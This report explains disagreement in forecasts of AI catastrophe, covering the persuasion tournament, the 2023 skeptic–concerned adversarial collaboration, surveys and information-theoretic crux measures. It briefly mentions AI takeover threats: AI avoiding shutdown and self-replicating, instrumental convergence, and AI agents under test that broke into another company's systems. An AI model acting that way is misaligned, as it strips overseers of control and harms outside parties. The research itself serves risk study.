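# Cruxes in forecasts of AI catastrophe: which questions drive the disagreement

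## How far estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and what a crux is

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, cause human extinction, or permanently take control of the future from humans. Two routes come up most often. In one, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended, and later find that they cannot take back control. In the other, people use AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by designing a virus. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so forecasters cannot calculate a frequency from past cases and must rely on argument, analogy and judgement. Some informed people put the chance for this century far below 1%, while others who have read much the same material put it above 50%.

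A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's probability for the outcome in dispute. Researchers look for cruxes because a probability alone doesn't show the reasoning behind it. If one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, and they can find a question that would change both estimates and is likely to be answered within a few years, they can at least agree on which evidence to watch for.

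### The spread of estimates

The best controlled measurement of the gap comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in one of the dangers (AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change) or superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-run questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's people within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 survivors.

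The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Everyone answered the same questions, so differing definitions cannot explain the gap. Participants also argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, so a lack of discussion is not an obvious explanation either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The two groups did about equally well on the short-run questions scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their record so far does not show which group to trust.

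Surveys reach many more people but require much less of them. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. In the general version of its question on the worst outcomes, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 edition, 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites these figures for comparison with its own. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

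The newest edition, which AI Impacts presents as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, though the researchers had answered in December 2024. The median on the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). With three versions of the question pooled, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median doubled, while the mean rose by two points. People tend to give round numbers for such estimates, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of respondents change their minds.

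Both figures call for some caution. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about one in ten, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its list. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the figures. The answers also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. And researchers who are good at building AI systems may not be good at forecasting how those systems will affect the world.

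### Why two "P(doom)" figures seldom compare

People in the field call such an estimate a "P(doom)", short for probability of doom, but they use the label for many different quantities.

Estimates differ first in the outcome they measure. In the tournament, the experts' median was four times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for extinction, and the superforecasters' was more than five times as high. These differences are nearly as large as the gap between the groups. Comparing the experts' 3% for extinction with the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe would therefore wrongly suggest that the two groups nearly agree. Other definitions of catastrophe set a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, but its examples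 of a catastrophe include a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause.

Loss of control is a separate outcome, since people could lose control of AI systems and survive. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His statement gives no probability and does not forecast extinction. A future in which AI systems rule over a large, well-fed human population could count as permanent disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey. It would not count as an existential catastrophe in Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 follow-up to the tournament, which defined the term as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer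 than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. One participant in that study lowered an estimate of existential catastrophe after moving some of the probability to an AI takeover that people survive.

Reports can misstate the date attached to an estimate as easily as the outcome. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" above 10%. The Los Angeles Times article that quotes him, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), opens with a summary that applies the same 10% to "this decade", which has only a few years left. Anyone who gives 10% for the next ten years must give at least 10% for the years to 2100, and perhaps far more, but an estimate of 10% by 2100 doesn't imply 10% within ten years. Some estimates are reported without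 any date. For example, the Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more.

The wording of a question can also add conditions. Experts in the 2025 study of 24 risks had to assume business as usual. A survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard added the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Most of that difference probably comes from who chooses to attend an event on AI extinction, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists the added word, the answer bands and the two-year gap between the surveys as possible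 causes.

Even small changes in wording can affect estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods covers four versions of the question from 2023. Three had median answers of 5%, and one had a median of 10%. The version with the higher median asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI. This is one way the general outcome could happen, so it cannot be more probable than the general outcome, yet the researchers who saw this version gave a higher median estimate. A difference of five percentage points between two surveys may therefore be due only to wording.

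Clearer definitions would reduce the disagreement but not remove it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND (2026), reaches that conclusion about a related question, when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. The text was drafted mainly with language models under the researchers' direction. It attributes part of the spread in forecasts to definitions, but reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still differ widely on timelines and on risk. The tournament results suggest the same is true of forecasts of catastrophe.

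### Double crux

The search for a crux draws heavily on a practice called double crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in California, taught at workshops in the 2010s. The practice spread through the rationality community, a loose group centered on the web forum LessWrong whose members try to catch errors in their own reasoning.

To find a double crux, two people who disagree about a claim each look for a belief that, if it turned out to be false, would make them give up their opinion. They then compare answers, looking for one statement that one of them thinks is true and the other thinks is false, and that would change either person's mind if they were wrong about it. Suppose one neighbour wants to close a shopping street to cars and another wants to keep it open. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about how closure affects the shops' takings,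 then the effect on takings is a double crux, and they can set the original question aside while they find out what happened to takings in towns that tried it. The new question is narrower and usually easier to check.

Often two people who disagree share no crux. One neighbour's crux may be about takings and the other's about ambulances. Proof about the takings would then change the first neighbour's mind but not the second's.

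Forecasters of AI catastrophe hold probabilities rather than a plain yes or no, so this report defines a crux more loosely, as a question whose answer would change someone's probability of catastrophe. A person at 25% already thinks catastrophe probably won't happen, but an answer could still move that 25% up or down, by a little or a lot. To find out how much a question matters to someone, one has to ask what probability they would hold after each possible answer.

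### Conditional forecasts and the weighted average

This kind of probability is a conditional forecast. If U is the ultimate question, the outcome in dispute, and C is another event that might settle part of it, then P(U given C) is the probability a person assigns to U supposing that C happens. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that a question had come out "yes" by 2030, and then to say how likely they would then think an existential catastrophe was by 2100.

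When forecasters suppose that C is true, they consider what they would learn from C, which can differ from what C would cause. For example, a strict AI treaty might make the world safer, but a forecaster who believes that governments sign such treaties only after a very serious scare could still raise their estimate of catastrophe on hearing of one.

A simple rule ties the conditional forecasts to the estimate a person holds today. If U happens, it happens either in a world where C came about or in a world where it did not, and the two parts add up to the whole:

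P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Today's estimate is thus the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, each weighted by its probability. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example with a crux about as large as the better ones in their study. A worried participant puts U at 25%. Good news, perhaps an advance in making AI systems do what their makers intend, has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and would lower the participant's estimate to 6.2%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

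Any three of these numbers determine the fourth. A forecaster who says "25% now, 40% if C happens, 25% if it doesn't" has made a mistake, because if C would raise the estimate, its absence has to lower it at least slightly. By the same rule, forecasters can't expect their estimates to move in a known direction. Someone who is sure of being at 35% next year has no reason to stay at 25% today.

How far each answer would move the estimate depends on how likely that answer is. In the example, the good news would lower the estimate by nearly 19 points, while its absence would raise it by fewer than 5, because the absence is four times as likely and the two changes, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out.

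### Likely questions and alarming events

The same arithmetic applies to a doubtful participant who puts U at 1%, again with figures from Rosenberg and colleagues. If a question has a 20% chance of a "yes", this person's estimate would rise to 3.37% on a "yes" and fall to 0.41% on a "no". Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average movement is a little under one percentage point, almost as large as the original estimate.

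Now suppose the same person gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a far more shocking event, such as an AI system locking the operators out of a national power grid for weeks, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 1% to 50% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls from 1% to about 0.95%. On average, the estimate would move by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the dull question would move it nearly ten times as much as the shocking one.

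Rosenberg and colleagues call an unlikely event that would greatly raise the estimate a red flag, and one that would greatly lower it a green flag. In some conversations about AI risk, people also use "crux" for red flags, but Rosenberg and colleagues reserve the word for questions that matter in expectation, which they rank by value of information. A list of red flags, however improbable, is useful to a government that needs to know when to respond urgently. Red flags do little to explain why two groups disagree, or to show whether the next few years will bring them closer, when both groups expect never to see these events.

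### Two parts of a disagreement

Conditional forecasts also show what kind of disagreement two people have. Suppose they differ only about how soon AI will be able to write code that improves itself, and agree that this would put humanity in serious danger. Their estimates of U are far apart today, but their estimates of U given C are the same, so the gap will close once they learn whether C is true. These differences between forecasts of observable events make up the evidential component of a disagreement.

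Another pair may expect the same events and still differ about U. One starts from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the other from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They have picked different reference classes (sets of past cases to compare the future with), and they may also differ in how much they trust long theoretical arguments or the people who make them. This worldview component of the disagreement remains when both sides accept the same observations, and a forecasting question that resolves in 2030 may not reduce it.

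## Bringing the two sides together to look for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with a smaller, more intensive study to find out how much of the disagreement was about evidence and how much came from worldview. Eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who thought it quite likely spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for cruxes together. Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in March 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to try to state both views fairly and agree on what evidence would change each side's mind. Psychologists developed the method for disputes that an experiment can test.

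### Adversarial collaboration in psychology

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) introduced the method under the name "adversarial collaboration", using a dispute between Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman. In earlier experiments, people had read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is an error, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people made it because they judge by resemblance to a typical case. Hertwig suspected that they misread the word "and", which can also join two separate groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted that the error would disappear with clearer wording.

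Hertwig and Kahneman designed three experiments together, while Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, or were bank tellers "and are" active feminists, a wording from Hertwig that was meant to be clearer. In the first experiment, students also judged an unrelated item (high school teachers). The averages were 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for the combination, so students still made the error. When the team dropped the unrelated item, the averages were 21.4 and 21.8, and the error disappeared. It returned when the team included five unrelated items. None of the three researchers had expected this pattern, and Hertwig and Kahneman explained it differently. They still disagreed at the end, but Mellers and colleagues argue that a collaboration succeeds if it produces surprising results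 and new hypotheses to test, even if nobody changes their mind.

Their suggested protocol asks each side to name results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and to say beforehand how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them later. After the first results, each side may propose one more experiment. The three believed the method was new until Edwin Locke told them about a similar collaboration that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published in 1988, on a dispute between Latham and Erez about goal-setting. They apologized in an *Erratum* (2001).

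Psychologists still use the method in this form. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) used two studies with 6,181 participants in total to test three rival hypotheses about how political ideology relates to ignoring evidence. But the two sides seldom convert each other, even when they can run experiments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that they rarely abandoned their original theory. More often they came away with a more detailed view of the problem, such as when each side's intuition holds. All 29 came from projects that were published or close to publication, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Philip Tetlock is also an author of the 2023 study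 on AI.

Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so Rosenberg and colleagues used forecasting questions instead, nearly all of them about events up to 2030. Participants who give conditional forecasts state in advance how much a result would change their view, much as Hertwig and Kahneman did for their arbiter. Hertwig and Kahneman soon had their data, but when the AI study ended, most of its questions were still years from being answered.

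### Who took part

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had impressed the researchers or other participants with well-reasoned forecasts and a cooperative manner. "Skeptic" is a relative term here, since many of them describe themselves as concerned about AI. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

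For the concerned group, the researchers sought people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, for example at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the people they chose also had strong public records in short-run forecasting, so both groups included good forecasters.

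The researchers picked people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups reflects that selection and not how far AI experts and superforecasters differ in general. The tournament is the better source for that. The groups were also very small. Each headline figure is the median of 11 forecasts, which is the estimate of the one person in the middle.

The funder's role in recruitment is defensible. Critics had complained after the tournament that it lacked people who could make the strongest case for concern, and a foundation that knows the field is well placed to find them. But this meant that the concerned group came largely through the network around Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Worried researchers outside that network might have given other reasons for concern and named other cruxes.

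The skeptics also put in much more work, with a median of 80 hours in all, compared with 31 for the concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. They gave the skeptics extra preparation, asking them to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and material on AI risk recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. But the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that they were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, and suggests that they may be more conscientious.

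This imbalance makes it harder to attribute the skeptics' low estimates to a lack of exposure to the case for concern. The concerned group spent well under half as much time and had no such extra preparation, so it is less clear how they would have responded to similar exposure to the skeptics' case.

### From 250 ideas to 37 forecasts

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and tried to find cruxes. The research team moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, asking follow-up questions and steering the conversation back to the disagreement. Between calls, the participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone turned combative.

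The researchers and participants proposed about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the team took about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 short forecasts. Four topics then got a more careful question and about an hour of each forecaster's time. The first two were AI regulation and a series of disasters in which AI kills growing numbers of people. The third, the replication question, was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The fourth was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. That question ran to 2070 instead of 2030.

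For each question the participants gave two numbers, P(C) and P(U given C). The researchers already had P(U), so they could calculate the remaining number by rearranging the weighted-average rule:

P(U given not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)) / (1 − P(C))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts U at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would put U at 28%. The formula gives (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%, as her estimate if it doesn't.

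This spared the participants a question, but any carelessness in the three numbers carries over into the fourth. People with very low estimates can easily give inconsistent answers. Someone who puts U at 0.1% and gives C a 5% chance can't consistently go above 2% for U given C, because 5% of 2% is already 0.1%. A higher answer, which might feel natural after ten minutes' thought, would make the probability of U without C negative.

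The conditional question also didn't specify whether participants should consider only what the event would cause or also what they would learn from it. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from the participants' explanations that most had also considered what they would learn. One concerned participant would lower their forecast to about 25% after a year of growth above 15%, because very powerful AI would probably have existed for that year without killing everyone. This doesn't imply that fast growth makes people safer. Similarly, the forecasts about AI regulation can't show which policies the participants would recommend. If some participants considered only what the event would cause, the group medians mix two kinds of answer.

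Participants may also have imagined different events when they considered a question resolving "yes". If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless incident that only technically meets the wording. Their conditional forecasts would then differ partly because they are about different events.

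### How far the estimates moved

The table shows each group's estimates of U at the start and at the end, as Rosenberg and colleagues report them.

| | Skeptic group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
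| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Relative to their starting values, though, both medians moved by a fifth, the skeptics' up and the concerned group's down. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed only to correct a typing error. Their mean fell even though their median rose. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

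Most of this movement probably had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six participants who lowered their estimates cited government and public responses to AI. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study began, and politicians had suddenly started talking about AI risk. One participant halved an estimate of 60%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely, and pointed to a public statement that most of the field's leading figures had signed. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which now seemed likely in at least the EU and the United States. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

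The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part, so it can't separate the effect of eight weeks of argument from the effect of the news that spring. If the participants' own explanations are right, the effect of argument alone was smaller than the change in the medians.

The strict definition of existential catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. A skeptic might agree that AI could kill most people but doubt that it would reach survivors in remote places, so Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1%, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe but still far below the concerned group's 32%.

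### Whether the two sides understood each other

One explanation for the stalemate in the tournament was that many participants had never fully understood the other side's case. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that even a smart newcomer might not absorb the arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study partly to test this explanation. In the final survey, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's version of them.

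The skeptics' own arguments fell under six headings. They argued that many things would all have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. They also argued that there is not enough evidence that AI systems would want to harm people, that humans will probably manage to control AI or align it with their values, and that 2100 is too soon. The concerned group's summary covered most of these arguments, but it had no separate heading for the lack of evidence about what AI systems would want or for the claim that 2100 is too soon.

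The concerned group argued that progress is fast, that aligning AI is a hard, unsolved problem, that competition makes developers careless, and that past frequencies are a poor guide to something so new. They also cited instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. The skeptics reproduced all five points but, as one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, left out the concerned group's claim that survival requires many things to go right. That claim leads to a high starting probability of extinction, whereas the skeptics' own first argument, that extinction requires a long chain of failures, leads to a low one. The omission may not mean much, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the claim.

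The survey makes it unlikely that the groups disagreed because they had missed each other's main points, but it can't rule out subtler misunderstandings. People can state an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. They didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, but some volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not.

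### When argument does change estimates

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found much more movement at a very different kind of event. It polled the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering common objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and 13 more on audience questions. One of Kestin's objections was that language models may be better placed to interpret human values because they learn from human writing. The event was not a debate, since nobody on stage was there to defend a low estimate of the risk. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves.

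Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same band. People who already knew more about the subject were much less likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who knew a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who knew a great deal, seven raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

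*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several reasons for caution about its results. After hearing the case for alarm, some people may have felt pressure to report a higher figure, even anonymously. Ten experts are too few to establish a trend. The survey's bands were also too wide to register small changes. The lowest band, "under 5%", would have covered every skeptic's estimate throughout the 2023 study.

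Even so, the Harvard results suggest why eight weeks of argument moved people less than one hour did. An argument can change someone's estimate a great deal when they first hear it, but much less once they have taken it into account. Nobody in the 2023 study was new to the arguments. The skeptics had been through the tournament, where Karger and colleagues had also found little persuasion in either direction, and the concerned group had thought about AI risk for a living. The shift at Harvard also doesn't show that the audience's estimates became more accurate, since a talk by an eloquent skeptic might have moved the same people the other way.

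Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the lack of persuasion means. One argued that if a long and complicated argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence the argument isn't good enough. This reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by going up to 2% or 3%, while people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in believing that their work matters. Another reader thought the worried side relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that it never has.

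The skeptics' resistance is some evidence against the concerned group's view, but the superforecasters earned their records on short-run questions, and their own arguments didn't bring the concerned group close to 1%. Psychologists seldom change each other's minds even when they have laboratory data, so a stalemate is weak evidence about which side is wrong. The institute has asked whether fewer participants, more time or in-person meetings would bring the two sides closer, and whether the same exercise on another topic with equally wide disagreement would end the same way.

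## Measuring how much a question matters

Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts on 37 questions and ranked the questions with two measures from information theory. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about the ultimate question, U, from the answer to another question, C. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the disagreement between two people should shrink, on average, once they know the answer to C. Average movement in percentage points would have been simpler, but a person whose forecast is 0.1% can hardly move at all on that scale.

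### Value of information

Both measures build on the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 100% scores 0, and lower probabilities score below 0. Alice, for example, puts U at 20%. In base-10 logarithms, which Rosenberg and colleagues use, she will score −0.699 if U happens and −0.097 if it doesn't. If 20% is the right probability, her average score will be 0.2 × (−0.699) + 0.8 × (−0.097), or −0.217.

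The size of that expected loss, 0.217, is the entropy of her estimate, a measure of how uncertain she is. Entropy is zero when an estimate is 0% or 100% and highest when it is 50%.

The other ingredient is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new estimate is from an old one. It is the score that a person would lose, on average, by staying at the old estimate q when the new estimate p is right:

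D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

VOI is the divergence that a person expects between their updated estimate and their present one, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

Alice gives C a 35% chance. She would go to 28% on a "yes" and to 15.7% on a "no". The calculation has three steps:

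- On a "yes", D(28%, 20%) = 0.28 × log 1.4 + 0.72 × log 0.9 = 0.0080.
- On a "no", D(15.7%, 20%) = 0.157 × log 0.785 + 0.843 × log 1.054 = 0.0027.
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

A VOI of 0.0045 is hard to interpret on its own, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the highest VOI any question could have. The most informative question about U is U itself, because its answer would move Alice's estimate to 100% or 0%. The VOI of that question equals the entropy of her current estimate, 0.217. Dividing 0.0045 by 0.217 gives the percent of maximum (POM), which is 2.08% when calculated from unrounded values. Alice therefore expects the answer to the original question to remove about a fiftieth of her uncertainty, which is typical of what the concerned group expected to learn from its better questions.

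A "yes" would leave Alice less certain than she is now, since 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is. Her entropy would rise to 0.258. A "no" would lower it to 0.189. The weighted average of the two is 0.213, which is 0.0045 below her current entropy, so VOI is also the expected fall in entropy.

This equivalence holds only if the forecasts obey the weighted-average rule. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus about joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, gives the same formula as computer code but drops that requirement. The forecaster supplies all four numbers, and the essay treats any inconsistency among them as information, because if thinking about C changed someone's view of U, then C was probably worth thinking about. In the essay's example, an expert starts at 10% for U and moves to 13% after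 working through a related question.

This looser version can mislead. Suppose the expert would say 13% whatever the answer to C turned out to be. Learning the answer would not change the forecast, yet the formula still gives a POM of 1.4%, because it compares the new 13% with the old 10%. The score reflects the value of thinking about the question rather than learning the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues ruled this out by calculating the fourth number from the other three, and they dropped 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, as logically incoherent.

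### Why a skeptic's scores must be small

A forecaster's current estimate limits how much they can expect it to change. By the weighted-average rule, a skeptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Even then, the estimate would have to fall to exactly zero in the other 90% of cases.

The chance that an estimate will end at or above some level can't exceed the present estimate divided by that level. This skeptic can assign at most a 1% chance to reaching 10%, and at most a 0.2% chance to reaching 50%. The limit covers everything the skeptic might learn by 2030, from all questions together, so a better question can't raise it.

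A worried forecaster has far more room to change their forecast. Someone at 25% could expect a 75% chance of ending up at 1% without contradicting themselves, provided they also expected a 25% chance of ending up at 97%.

The same limit keeps the skeptics' VOI small in absolute terms. The maximum is 0.0034 for a person at 0.1% and 0.244 for a person at 25%, about 70 times as much. The most extreme question described above, which has a 10% chance of raising the skeptic's forecast to 1% and a 90% chance of lowering it to zero, has a VOI of only 0.0010. Alice's question has a VOI more than four times as high, although it would resolve only 2% of her uncertainty, compared with 29% for the skeptic's question.

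Anyone who is confident about U must have a low VOI, whether or not the confidence is justified, so a low VOI isn't evidence of a closed mind. The calculation also doesn't show whether 0.1% was a reasonable starting probability.

### Value of discrimination

To measure disagreement between two people, Rosenberg and colleagues ask what each would gain, in logarithmic score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other is right. The sum of the two gains is a symmetric version of the divergence:

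Disagreement(p, q) = D(p, q) + D(q, p)

VOD is two forecasters' current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer to a question, C. For an invented pair, Ruth and Daniel, C might be whether an AI system will, by 2030, have run a profitable company for a year without human help.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 30% | 1% |
| P(C) | 50% | 10% |
| P(U given C) | 40% | 5.5% |
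| P(U given not C) | 20% | 0.5% |

Their disagreement is 0.472 now and would be 0.365 after a "yes" or 0.331 after a "no". The formula weights these two figures using a single P(C), but Ruth puts it at 50% and Daniel at 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues pool such forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Ruth's odds are 1 and Daniel's are 1/9, so the geometric mean is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%.

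The expected disagreement is then 0.25 × 0.365 + 0.75 × 0.331 = 0.339, and VOD is 0.472 − 0.339 = 0.133. The best possible question would bring the pair into complete agreement, so POM is VOD divided by their present disagreement, or 28%. For the typical pair in the study, no question reached 6%.

Rosenberg and colleagues pool odds partly because the pooled chances of C and of not C then add up to 100%. For this pair, the geometric means of the probabilities would be 22% and 67%, which add up to only 89%. Pooling odds gives a very different result from a simple average when one person is nearly certain. For example, pooling 50% with 0.1% gives about 3%, whereas averaging them gives 25%. If a skeptic thinks an event is almost impossible, VOD will therefore depend mostly on what happens to the disagreement when the event doesn't occur.

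Neither Ruth nor Daniel believes the pooled P(C) of 25%. If it were right, Ruth's estimate after the answer would average 25% instead of 30%, and Daniel's would average 1.75% instead of 1%. Each expects no movement on average under their own P(C). Some of the expected convergence therefore comes from assuming that both are partly wrong about C, which is reasonable when two people disagree about an event that will soon settle the matter.

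VOD can also be negative, in which case the question is a divergent crux. Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree that another event has a 20% chance of happening. Ruth's forecast would fall to 10% if it happened and rise to 35% if it didn't, while Daniel's would stay at 1% either way. The expected gap is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 34 = 29 percentage points, the same as today. On the logarithmic scale, however, their expected disagreement rises from 0.472 to 0.488, so VOD is −0.016.

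The same happens whenever two people agree on a question's probability but its answer would change only one person's forecast, because disagreement on this scale grows faster than the gap in percentage points. A slightly negative VOD may therefore mean only that the answer would affect one side's forecast and not the other's.

### What the logarithmic scale changes

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many of their forecasters were near zero, and because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%. VOI alone, however, ranks the second change higher, with a divergence of 0.0015, nearly nine times the 0.00017 for the first. Logarithms narrow the gap, since the second change is 30 times as large in percentage points, but the first change ranks higher only when each VOI is divided by its maximum. The first is then 4.9% of what a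 person at 0.1% could learn, and the second is 0.8% of what a person at 15% could learn.

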